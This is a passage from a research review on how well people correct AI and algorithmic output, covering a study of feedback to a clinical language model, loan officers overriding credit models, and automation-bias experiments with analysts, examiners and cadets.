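The second review gives some evidence that wrong facts got through the first. The program calculated 2,971 recommendations from the approved facts, and the physician changed 135 of them (4.5%). About 125 of these changes were valid corrections. For one patient with colon cancer, the program recommended a PET-CT scan because an earlier CT scan had supposedly shown suspicious findings. The physician removed the recommendation, noting that the CT scan had shown no sign that the cancer had spread. Since the program applies its rules mechanically, the wrong fact about the CT scan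 had probably passed the first review. About 17 of the 125 corrections fixed this general kind of error, a wrong conclusion about whether the patient needed a test or had already had it.

In another case, the program recommended genetic testing for a patient with breast cancer because she was under 65, but gave her age as 62 when she was 55. Correcting her age changed the explanation but not the recommendation, since the rule applied either way. Wrong dates accounted for nearly half of the 125 corrections.

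The physician made about 49 of the corrections because the rules did not suit the patient. One patient had kidney failure and an enlarged heart, which the program treated as possible signs that the cancer was affecting other organs, so it recommended a PET-CT scan. The physician judged that the cancer had not caused either condition and removed the scan. A clinician who checked only whether the record mentioned these conditions would have found no error and left the recommendation in place. Reviewing the final list as well as the facts gave the physician a chance to catch errors in the rules.

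### Correcting an AI that goes on making decisions

A concept bottleneck model or a set of guideline rules applies a fixed calculation after a correction. A language model managing a case over several days makes new decisions after each correction, and it may interpret the correction in ways the clinician did not intend.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this by replaying 300 patient cases to AI systems in stages. The cases included 96 heart patients from a Chinese hospital, 96 from an American one and 108 teaching cases. At each stage, the AI saw only the test results available by then and recommended further tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient. A separate AI judge identified the first decision that contained an error or could have harmed the patient.

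The researchers then returned to that point and ran the next two stages four times, changing only the feedback. The AI received no feedback, a bare rejection that told it to reconsider, a detailed correction (the problem, the right action and the reason), or the same detailed correction written as ordinary prose. Clinicians who did not know which feedback the AI had received rated the results for 150 of these errors.

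| Feedback | Original error gone at the next stage | New, potentially unsafe problem within two stages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| Detailed correction | 73.6% | 30.2% |

Rejection alone fixed barely more errors than no feedback. About a quarter of the errors disappeared without feedback, perhaps because new test results helped the AI correct itself. Detailed corrections resolved nearly three-quarters, and the prose version did about as well (72.6%). An override button that only rejects a recommendation would therefore stop that action but do little to improve the AI's next decision.

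However, new and potentially unsafe problems were 10.5 points more common after detailed corrections than after bare rejections. The confidence interval runs from about 2 to 19 points, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Chen and colleagues suggest that a correction can go out of date. For example, the AI may keep following advice that was right on Monday even if new results on Tuesday make it wrong.

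The data give some support to this explanation. Claims that the current evidence did not support made up 21% of the new problems after detailed corrections and 13% after bare rejections. Multiplying these shares by the rates in the table gives about 6.3 and 2.6 percentage points, a difference of 3.7. By this rough estimate, these outdated or invented claims account for only about a third of the extra problems. The rest are other mistakes, such as omitted tests or unsuitable treatments, whose cause is unclear.

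Detailed corrections still worked much better overall than bare rejections. In 39.6% of cases with a detailed correction, the AI fixed the error, made a defensible next decision and caused no new potentially unsafe problem within two stages. After a bare rejection, this can have happened in at most 15% of cases, because the AI resolved the error and made a safe, defensible decision at the next stage in only 15%.

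Clinicians who reviewed the 150 supposed errors confirmed only 84. The pattern held among those 84: detailed corrections resolved the error 54 percentage points more often than bare rejections did, but also led to new problems 11 points more often. A language model wrote the corrections, and clinicians rated 72% of them as clinically valid and found that 9% introduced a risk of their own. A physician who knew the patient might write better corrections, or might write only a few words when busy.

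The experiment tests how AI systems respond to correction. It doesn't test whether clinicians notice errors, because the AI received feedback automatically once the judge had found one. In practice, a clinician has to find the error first. Suppose clinicians noticed a third of the errors, as the physicians reviewing replies to patients did, and wrote a detailed correction for each. These corrections would resolve 73.6% of the noticed errors, and 24.0% of the others would disappear without feedback. In total, about 41% of the errors would be gone by the next stage, compared with 24% if nobody checked the AI.

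## Do loan officers improve on the credit model's output?

When a business applies for a loan, the lender's software collects data about the business and estimates how likely it is to repay. It turns this estimate into a score or a set of recommended terms, which a loan officer can accept or change. The officer's version is final, so a change always takes effect, unlike a correction to a feature in a concept bottleneck model. It is much harder to find out whether the change improved on the software's output.

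*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a Chinese company lends to small businesses. Its AI model analyses more than 20,000 variables, including the applicant's credit history and spending. The model recommends whether to approve the loan and suggests an amount, interest rate and term, even for applicants it would reject. The company then assigns the case at random to a loan officer, who talks to the applicant online for about 30 minutes, makes the final decision and records the reasons.

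The company had already tried working without officers, letting the AI make every decision from 2021 to mid-2023. It brought officers back after regulators capped its interest rates at 24%, which meant it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. It also faced stronger competition and wanted to lend to a wider range of businesses, some of them harder to judge from data alone.

### Why errors are hard to count

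Researchers judge loan officers' changes to a credit model's output by profits or late payments over many loans, because one loan's outcome is weak evidence of whether the model's estimate was right. If the model gives each of 100 borrowers a 5% risk of default and five of them default, its estimate was right for the group, and the defaults don't clearly show that it was wrong for any borrower. Lenders also have to wait months or years to see whether a borrower repays, whereas researchers who plant an error in a scan know the right answer from the start.

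Rejected applicants pose a different problem, because no one learns whether they would have repaid. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 200 applicants, and officers approve 50 of them anyway. If 45 of the 50 repay, the officers have corrected 45 wrong rejections. The share of wrong rejections they corrected depends on how many of the other 150 would have repaid. If none would have, the officers corrected all of them. If 120 would have, the officers corrected only 45 of 165, or 27%.

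The terms of a loan can also affect whether the borrower repays it. A higher interest rate makes repayment harder, and a customer short of cash may pay its most generous supplier first. An officer's change can therefore help cause the outcome that seems to confirm it.

### What officers know that the model does not

The usual argument for keeping loan officers is that they have soft information, meaning knowledge that is hard to put into a database. The officers at the Chinese company noted, for instance, that a borrower's son was willing to help with repayments, or that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. A model's data can include the debts, which are hard information, but may not include the reason for them.

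Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, ran a randomised experiment to test whether lenders' own knowledge improves on a model. The 428 lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, meaning they let customers pay after delivery. All used Credit2B, a service whose neural network scores each customer from 0 to 100 and recommends a credit limit. In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit, with instructions to use it if they had private information about a customer. The lenders did not know they were in an experiment.

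The lenders with the slider moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and a few large increases, without increasing their total lending. Over the next two months, the share of credit that customers failed to pay on time fell 13% more for these lenders than for the control group. Their customers' average credit score, calculated by a separate company, rose two to three points more on a scale of 0 to 100.

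Almost all of the improvement came from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies, and for private ones that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than those without it. Costello and colleagues conclude that the model's output already reflected most public information, so lenders could add something only where such information was scarce. They did not preregister these subgroups, which makes a chance finding more likely, although earlier research had given them reason to expect that lenders know most about obscure companies.

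Results were worse for customers that had many suppliers competing for their business. Lenders with the slider had more late payments from these customers than the control group did, and the customers' average credit score fell by 1.2 points more. But these lenders' total orders grew by 68% more than the control group's, so they may have knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. An edit made for that reason looks wrong if judged by repayment alone, but the model predicted only late payment, and the lenders also cared about revenue.

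The experiment compares more discretion with less, because the control group could also depart from the model. Before the slider appeared, the amount a customer owed already differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. The software did not record how lenders moved the slider, so the researchers inferred its use from the amounts lent. Two months is also a short time to judge credit, and most of the late payments were probably not defaults, since the main measure counted bills up to 30 days overdue. Costello sat on an advisory board for the company that ran the service.

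Some of the benefit may have come from the generous new limits themselves rather than the lenders' foresight. One customer promised a supplier that it would eventually pay because the supplier had been "cool enough to give us 45 day terms". Costello and colleagues cite this as an example of private information, but it could equally show that good terms make a customer more willing to pay.

### Overriding rejections, amounts and rates

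The officers in the Chinese study often overrode the AI's recommendations. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. The AI had recommended rejecting 61% of them.

| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount (yuan) | 126,947 | 161,846 |
| Annual interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Term (months) | 16.6 | 24.6 |
| Estimated profit per loan (yuan) | 12,109 | 13,153 |

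By these estimates, the officers raised the average profit per loan by about 9%. The average gain was only 0.209% of the amount lent, or 209 yuan on a loan of 100,000 yuan. The effect varied widely between loans, and in about 43% of them the officer's changes reduced the estimated profit.

The profit on the AI's terms is hypothetical, because each borrower received only the officer's terms. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers given a smaller credit line would have borrowed proportionally less and repaid just as reliably. For applicants the AI would have rejected, they assumed that the company would have lent to someone else at the previous month's average rate.

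These assumptions matter because the officers earned more mainly by lending more. Suppose the AI recommends lending 100,000 yuan for a year at 18%, and the officer lends 160,000 at 15%. If the borrower repays everything at the end, the interest is 24,000 yuan on the officer's terms and 18,000 on the AI's, a gain of 6,000 before the cost of funds. But if the company could have lent the extra 60,000 to another reliable borrower at 18%, it would have earned 28,800 in total, 4,800 more than on the officer's terms. The estimates could also understate the officers' gains, since some borrowers would have refused the AI's higher rate and gone to a competitor.

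Very few borrowers in the sample failed to repay their principal, so Chen and colleagues could not test whether officers prevented defaults. The AI may still have been right to reject so many of the borrowers, because some who count as good risks may have repaid only under pressure. China does not allow personal bankruptcy, and the company pursues overdue debts by visiting borrowers, contacting their relatives and, if necessary, suing.

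Loans that officers approved despite the AI's rejection earned less than loans the AI had approved. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the officers' changes to the amount, rate and term, overriding a rejection had no significant link to added profit. The 61% is a share of approved loans. The share of the AI's rejections that officers overturned is unknown because privacy law prevented the company from keeping records of applicants it turned down.

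### When officers help and when they do harm

The company assigned applications to officers at random and kept the officers' notes, so Chen and colleagues could compare the circumstances in which officers added or lost money. The effects in the table are differences in the officer's contribution, as a percentage of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
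|---|---|---|
| Notes mention family support for the borrower | 12.7% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +0.44 |
| Officer approves the loan at a peak hour | 25.6% | −0.23 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | 41.1% | −0.70 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1.00 |
| Borrower also has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.47 |

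Soft information helped, but the losses in the lower rows of the table are larger. The officers' contribution was a percentage point lower on loans to borrowers from their own hometown, which suggests favouritism rather than useful knowledge about the borrower. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind made changes that were less profitable.

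Chen and colleagues attribute the last row to algorithm aversion, which means avoiding an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. The AI should be better than a person at working out what several debts mean together, and one officer said that "we have better judgement than the model". But the officers may have trusted the AI as much on these loans as on others and found its output harder to improve on. The researchers also treat an officer's request for documents the AI had already processed as a sign of aversion, though it might equally be a sign of care.

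In July 2024, the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of their recent loans. Before then, it had no formal evaluation policy, and officers may have focused on how many loans they approved. After the change, notes about family support and business prospects were more strongly linked to added profit, and the losses from hometown ties were no longer statistically significant. However, the losses on borrowers with other debts and the losses under peer pressure both grew. With more to lose from a bad loan, officers seem to have relied more on their own judgement, including when the AI's was better. The company also separated its loan approval and sales departments at about this time, which could explain part of the difference.

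### Reviewing the same data as the model

Officers might improve on a model even without private information, if they interpret the same facts differently. Woo, Kim and Ryu (2026), in *Second Opinions*, tested this using 2007 to 2020 loan data from LendingClub, an American company that matched borrowers with investors. An algorithm set each borrower's interest rate, and the company selected some borrowers at random for a human check. Woo and colleagues compared checked and unchecked borrowers whose credit profiles were identical on paper.

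Borrowers whom the reviewers checked received significantly higher interest rates. With these increases, the rates also predicted defaults better than the algorithm's rates alone. Higher rates could themselves have caused some defaults, but a further analysis using a 2016 disruption to LendingClub's funding indicated that the reviewers had mainly identified borrowers who were already riskier.

The random selection makes this stronger evidence than a comparison in which staff choose which cases to review. But LendingClub also checked some borrowers for other reasons, and if those reasons did not appear in the credit profiles, the checked borrowers may have been riskier from the start. The check could also have uncovered facts that the algorithm lacked, in which case the reviewers were not just reading the same information differently. Woo and colleagues accept that some of the increases may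 reflect caution rather than insight. A reviewer who raises everyone's rate by at least two points will overcharge many reliable borrowers, even if the largest increases go to the riskiest borrowers.

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, studied what helps loan officers disagree with an algorithm at the right time. In their field experiment, evaluators decided on loan applications with either limited or rich information about the applicant, and with or without the algorithm's reasons for its recommendation. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone, though the size of the benefit varied across the four conditions.

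*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) presents the study as evidence that loan officers do better when their employer encourages them to question AI. However, the encouragement was indirect: the researchers varied the information on the screen and did not tell evaluators to disagree more often. Lu explains in the same article that showing the algorithm's reasons hardly changed how often evaluators disagreed, but made their overrides more selective and more effective. The gains came from a fairly small number of cases, and evaluators who disagreed too much made worse decisions.

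Evaluators were best at judging when to disagree with the algorithm if it seemed to contradict itself, for example by recommending that an applicant be rejected while listing mostly factors in the applicant's favour. Similarly, in the CORA experiment, physicians usually kept their right answers if they thought the cited passages did not support the AI's wrong one. By contrast, evaluators whose way of judging applicants differed from the algorithm's disagreed with it more often but did not make better decisions as a result.

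Loan officers' overrides mainly prevented wrongful rejections, and risky approvals did not rise significantly. A lender that tracked only defaults would have missed this benefit, because wrongly rejected applicants never appear in default figures.

A related experiment at an Asian microloan company suggests that an explanation is most useful to someone who has enough information to check it. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators made the best decisions when they had both a lot of information about the applicant and the machine's explanation. The combination also reduced gender bias. Evaluators apparently reconsidered the case and noticed connections in the data that they had overlooked.

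### Overrides that lower returns

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit than those underwritten by humans and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The algorithm and the human underwriters did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans.

Part of the difference came from pricing. Car lenders bid against one another for each loan. In an earlier version of the study, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) found that human underwriters charged 0.44 percentage points less interest than the algorithm. Lower rates won more loans but made each one less profitable. According to Chen and colleagues, the underwriters had an incentive to win bids and were worse than the algorithm at processing hard information in complicated cases.

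This experiment compared people with an algorithm, so it does not measure how well underwriters would have corrected the algorithm's recommendations. But the motive it identifies could make those corrections worse too. The trade creditors with the slider took more risk on customers they were competing for, and the Chinese officers also charged less than the AI recommended.

Bankers who revise an AI's output don't always make it worse. For *My Advisor, Her AI, and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) worked with a large European savings bank to produce investment advice, some from an AI alone and some from an AI and a banker together. The results did not show the bankers overriding good advice, which the researchers had considered possible.

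### Overrides and discrimination

An AI recommendation can be accurate but unfair. If men in a lender's records repaid slightly more often than women, a model that used gender might predict repayment better, but it would treat individual women worse because of their sex. European law relies partly on human oversight to prevent this kind of harm.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, is a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether such oversight works. The study recruited 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking from Italy and Germany. Each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

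The applicants were real people who had earlier played a game. In the banking version, each received 100 units of play money, which grew to 300, and could return any amount of it to the lender. The bankers were paid according to what one of their chosen applicants had returned, so they had a reason to pick trustworthy people.

The researchers assigned each professional to work alone, with a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, or with a "fair" AI that did not. Both versions of the generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The professionals knew which kind of AI they had, and those with the generic one read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

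The warning made no apparent difference. Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the two AIs equally often, in 55% of cases. This is very weak reliance, since someone choosing at random from each pair would match the AI half the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following the AI, but those with an AI earned no more than those without one.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Participants without AI tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI participants favoured men instead. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality, perhaps because German and Italian participants tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Participants' own preferences affected their choices about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

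EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, although choosing between strangers in an online game for a few euros is very different from approving a loan. A bank's officers would know more about each applicant and might have to justify a decision to a manager, but that might not make them fairer. In interviews after the experiment, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

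The generic AI for banking was more accurate than the fair one, at 91.7% compared with 84.5%, so a participant could have lost money by rejecting its biased recommendations. A lender that judges overrides only by repayment would count some of these corrections as mistakes.

Loan officers can also introduce their own biases. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Human–Algorithmic Bias* that evaluators on a microlending platform favoured women, both because they believed women were more creditworthy and because they preferred to lend to women regardless of creditworthiness.

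### Why credit looks better than medical imaging

Loan officers seem to improve on AI more often than radiologists and pathologists do, but part of the difference is in what researchers measure. Suppose a credit model makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 are wrong. An officer changes 30 of them, fixing 20 errors and spoiling 10 correct recommendations. Ninety errors remain, so a lending study would report that the officer improved on the model. But the officer corrected only 20% of the model's errors, and that is the rate a study with planted errors would report. None of the lending studies planted errors, so their good results are compatible with correction rates as low as those in medicine.

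Officers can also choose where to intervene. The trade creditors made their largest changes for obscure companies, where they were most likely to know something useful, and could leave the model's recommendation alone elsewhere. A radiologist in a reader study has to judge every image, even when they have nothing to add, and researchers have often filled the set with cases that the AI got wrong.

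These differences in method do not explain everything. Lending studies usually compare an officer using the model with the model alone, and some medical experiments allow the same comparison. The physicians who consulted CORA and the pathologists who diagnosed lung tissue with AI were both less accurate than the AI alone.

Private information most plausibly explains the remaining difference. The pathologists and the AI examined the same slides, so the pathologists could improve on it only by interpreting the tissue better. The Chinese loan officers had also spoken to the applicant for half an hour. A doctor who has examined a patient has a similar advantage, but most reader studies remove it by showing only images. The LendingClub reviewers may be an exception, if they really did improve on the algorithm with the same data.

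If this explanation is right, the officers' advantage should shrink as lenders put more of what their staff know into their models. The slider already made no difference for companies with social media accounts. *Managers versus Machines* (2022) describes commercial loans where a scorecard gives a preliminary rating and a manager sets the final one, sometimes several steps away. An algorithm predicted the manager's rating with more than 95% accuracy, using financial data and recorded assessments such as the quality of the borrower's management. This suggests that a bank could automate many of its managers' adjustments, although the figure is less impressive if managers left most ratings alone, and it doesn't establish that their changes were right.

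Soft information can also become data. Chen and colleagues trained a language model to recognise topics such as family support and business prospects in the Chinese loan officers' notes. The lender could feed the same notes into its credit model, but someone would still have to talk to the applicant and decide whether a son's promise to help was believable.

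## Do intelligence analysts catch wrong machine output?

Intelligence analysts work out what other countries, armed groups or criminals are doing, so that a commander, minister or investigator can decide how to respond. Like loan officers, they may wait years to learn whether a judgement was right, and often never find out. They have far more material than they can examine, so software processes much of it first, and each result is an intermediate finding. For example, an object detector marks vehicles in satellite images, and a translation program translates intercepted messages into the analyst's language. A fingerprint or face search ranks the most similar people in a database, and a language model summarises hundreds of reports.

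A wrong finding can pass through several people. Suppose a detector labels a row of fuel lorries as missile launchers. If the image analyst accepts the label and reports launchers, a second analyst will combine that report with others, and the commander may see only the final assessment.

Public experiments with working analysts are rare. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of AI for analysing public material, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible use. In the only directly relevant evidence it cites, ten expert reviewers accepted fake reports about cyber threats as often as they accepted real ones.

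Most of the evidence therefore comes from studies of people other than intelligence analysts. Forensic examiners and document reviewers are the most similar to analysts, because they check similar findings for a living. Military cadets are less similar, and online volunteers looking for letters on a grey background are the least similar.

### Working analysts

In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) watched six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency use a program that helps them identify serial sex offenders. The analyst picks one crime, and the program ranks other crimes by the probability that the same person committed both. It also shows what contributed to each score, such as the distance between the crimes or the difference in the victims' ages.

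Over 16 sessions with real cases, the analysts used the AI's rankings selectively and often checked them against a table of the offender's behaviour in each crime. The table does not depend on the AI's predictions. The analysts may have checked more carefully than usual because two researchers were in the room taking notes. Every list of 20 crimes contained at least one that belonged to the series, so the study could not show what analysts do when the program ranks the right crime too low for them to see. That is probably the hardest error to correct in a database of about 37,000 cases.

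*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in live use at a security operations centre, where analysts decide whether alerts from a computer network are real attacks. The assistant and the analysts reached opposite verdicts on seven cases, and in all seven the assistant had drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as harmless. Only one was a clear error by the assistant, which had treated a computer's visit to a legitimate website as a sign of infection because some malware uses the same site.

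The analysts caught that false alarm. But if the assistant had called a real attack harmless and the analyst had agreed, the case would not be among the seven.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 32 US government analysts. The analysts had no AI assistant and judged whether each picture was a real photograph or AI-generated. Their accuracy was 72% before a half-hour training session and 9 percentage points higher after it (confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real photographs, which they had often mistaken for fakes.

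This tests the skill that correction requires, since an analyst who cannot recognise a fabricated picture cannot correct software that treats it as evidence. The analysts had unlimited time and were looking only for fabrications, so they would probably do worse in ordinary work.

In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), 29 soldiers in Germany had half an hour to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. The 14 soldiers with an AI search and summary tool came closer to the answers of experienced analysts than the 15 with a keyword search. The tool helped most with short factual questions and made no significant difference on questions that called for a longer argument.

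Two of the questions were trick questions, including one that asked which other nations took part in the American air strike that followed the attack, when the right answer was none. The AI search got both wrong because the language model always found some passage that could serve as an answer. Nitzl and colleagues scored the soldiers' answers against experts' answers, which measures how much the tool helped but not how often its users corrected it.

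### Ranked fingerprints and faces

Fingerprint examiners have worked with ranked machine output for decades. An automated search compares a print from a crime scene with a database and lists the most similar ones, and the examiner decides whether any match. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (*The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, 2012) added 3,680 such lists to the normal casework of 23 examiners. Each list had 15 candidates, and the researchers varied the position of the matching print.

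The true match's position in the list affected how often examiners wrongly excluded it or called the comparison inconclusive. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, and examiners made them even when the true match was further down. Each print looked the same wherever it was listed, so the ranking must have influenced the examiners' judgement. In ordinary work, the true match is usually near the top, so it makes sense for examiners to expect it there, but this expectation can mislead them when the search ranks the wrong person first.

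In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of candidate faces from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than 50% of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

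This task has no unaided baseline, because nobody could search a passport database by eye. The software also makes the task harder by design, since it fills the list with the strangers who look most like the applicant. The officers' results suggest that using a system daily does not teach people to correct it, perhaps because they seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong. The examiners' advantage may come from their training, but agencies may also have selected people who were already good with faces.

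### Reviewers of classified documents

At Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, technical experts review documents to decide whether they contain classified information. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making* (Stites, Howell and Baxley, 2023) tested 14 of these reviewers on 24 paragraphs about a weapon system. A quarter of the paragraphs came with a wrong automated classification suggestion, and another quarter came with no suggestion, as a baseline.

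When a machine learning model wrongly labelled a classified paragraph "unclassified", the reviewers' accuracy fell by 25% from the baseline. Stites and colleagues withheld the actual rates for security reasons. If the reviewers recognised 80% of classified paragraphs without the model, for example, they would have recognised 60% after the wrong suggestion.

The model also displayed a score and highlighted the terms it had used. When a second, rule-based program gave wrong suggestions without this information, the reviewers' accuracy did not fall significantly. The researchers conclude that the score and highlighting made the model's wrong suggestions more persuasive. However, the two programs differed in other ways, and an experiment with 14 people could easily have missed a smaller effect from the second program.

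A follow-up used whole documents of up to 113 pages. Correct suggestions roughly doubled accuracy on classified documents. Only seven reviewers took part, so the effect of wrong suggestions was too uncertain to interpret. Reviewers were more confident when they accepted a wrong "unclassified" label than when they correctly rejected one, so a supervisor who double-checked only the decisions they felt unsure about would have missed some of the most serious errors.

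### Friendly and enemy aircraft

Two large experiments used the same military task. Participants saw an aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

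Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice, counting changes to both right and wrong answers. After AI advice, people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI switched about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least and 16% for those with the most.

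Horowitz and Kahn also found that, among people who had done poorly in practice rounds, about half of switches led to the right answer for those who knew least about AI, and nearly 70% for those who knew most. Most participants found the task hard even without time pressure. They averaged 2.65 right answers out of five in practice, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so their switches are weak evidence of automation bias.

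In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These totals include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

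Even these figures probably understate how often wrong advice overturned a right judgement. Kahn and colleagues describe the 516 trials as those in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, four-ninths of them with AI advice, would produce only about 524 trials with advice, whether or not the AI agreed with the cadet. The analysis therefore seems to include trials in which the AI and the cadet's first answer agreed. A cadet whose first answer was already wrong could not switch to the AI's wrong answer, and so would count as having resisted it.

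In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, wrong advice overturned about 11% of the cadets' correct first answers (8.3 out of 77) and 35% of the civilians' (18.2 out of 52).

The same problem affects the study's other main result, that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. A cadet whose first answer was correct and who kept it after receiving correct advice would count as having rejected the advice, so the true rejection rate could be much lower.

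The cadets seem to have resisted wrong advice better than the civilians, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped. The cadets were also better at the task, and they took part in 2025, three years after the civilians, when people had seen many more AI mistakes. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but such adjustments are imperfect. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in the experiment these advisers were wrong as often as the others.

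Accepting a machine's error and rejecting its correct output have both led to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn note that failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Kahn and colleagues describe the opposite case, the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

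### Boxes around the wrong object

The most systematic evidence on different kinds of machine error comes from a task that barely resembles intelligence work. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments, run for Sandia, in which online workers looked for a letter T with a perfectly centred crossbar among similar shapes on a cloudy background. In the first experiment, without AI help, they answered 80% correctly and found about 74% of the targets. In the other four, a simulated AI drew a box around each target it had supposedly found.

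The table shows how often workers still answered correctly after the AI made an error. The second experiment used workers with a record of reliable work, and the AI made several kinds of error. The third used ordinary workers, and its figures in the table come from versions in which the AI made only one kind of error.

| Workers and type of AI error | AI 70% accurate | AI 80% accurate | AI 90% accurate |
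|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable workers, false box | 94% | 97% | 89% |
| Reliable workers, missed target | 66% | 67% | 52% |
| Ordinary workers, false box | 78% | 74% | 64% |
| Ordinary workers, missed target | 48% | 43% | 37% |

Like the radiologists in Nottingham, the workers were better at rejecting false marks than at finding what the AI had missed. They also tended to correct a smaller share of errors when the AI was more accurate, although the trend was not statistically significant among the ordinary workers in the table. A more accurate AI still gave better results overall. Reliable workers left about four targets unfound when the 70% accurate AI missed 12, and about two when the 90% accurate AI missed four.

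The ordinary workers scored far below the 74% that people achieved alone, partly because of how Matzen and colleagues removed careless participants. They excluded anyone who scored below 60% overall. In the first experiment, this removed more than a third of the workers, many of whom had been clicking at random. In the later experiments, a worker who copied the AI without looking for the T would have scored at least 70% and stayed in. The reliable workers are the better comparison, and they too found fewer of the targets the AI missed than people working alone had found.

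Workers also rejected a larger share of false boxes when these made up more of the AI's errors. When the AI was 90% accurate, they rejected 89% of false boxes if these were two-thirds of its errors, and 50% if they were one-third. Errors that are easy to spot may remind people to keep checking.

The last two experiments varied which images or errors the instructions described as most important. Workers told that images without a target mattered most found 36% to 51% of the targets the AI had missed, depending on its accuracy. Those told that all images mattered equally found 20% to 30%. The first group apparently took the instruction as a reason to search every unmarked image. Workers warned directly to look out for missed targets found only 30% to 32%. Everyone received two dollars regardless of their answers, so these experiments tested the effect of instructions, not of real stakes.

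Expertise may offer more protection against wrong output. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues tested people on photographs that might contain the curved cooling towers found at many power stations. Online workers were less accurate with wrong output from a simulated AI than with no output. A small group of nuclear experts did no worse with wrong output than with none, and right output helped them.

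This result is encouraging, but recognising a cooling tower is easy for a nuclear expert. The passport officers and document reviewers also had relevant experience, but they had harder judgements to make. Gastelum and colleagues expect that experts may respond more like novices when they look at unfamiliar equipment.

### Sources and confidence

Intelligence agencies have rules that should help analysts notice a bad finding, whether it comes from a person or a machine. In the United States, Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and how uncertain they are, and to separate evidence from assumptions. Under NATO doctrine, as Nitzl and colleagues describe it, analysts rate the likelihood of an event on a five-point scale, then use a three-point scale to rate their confidence based on the quality of the information. An analyst might consider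 it very likely that a factory makes weapons but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on one informant.

AI output meets these standards only in part. The crime-linkage program gives the likelihood of each match as a probability, but not how reliable the police records behind it are. A language model can add a source and a confidence rating to every sentence, but the source may not support the sentence and the rating may have no basis in the evidence. The German search tool always listed its sources but still got both trick questions wrong.

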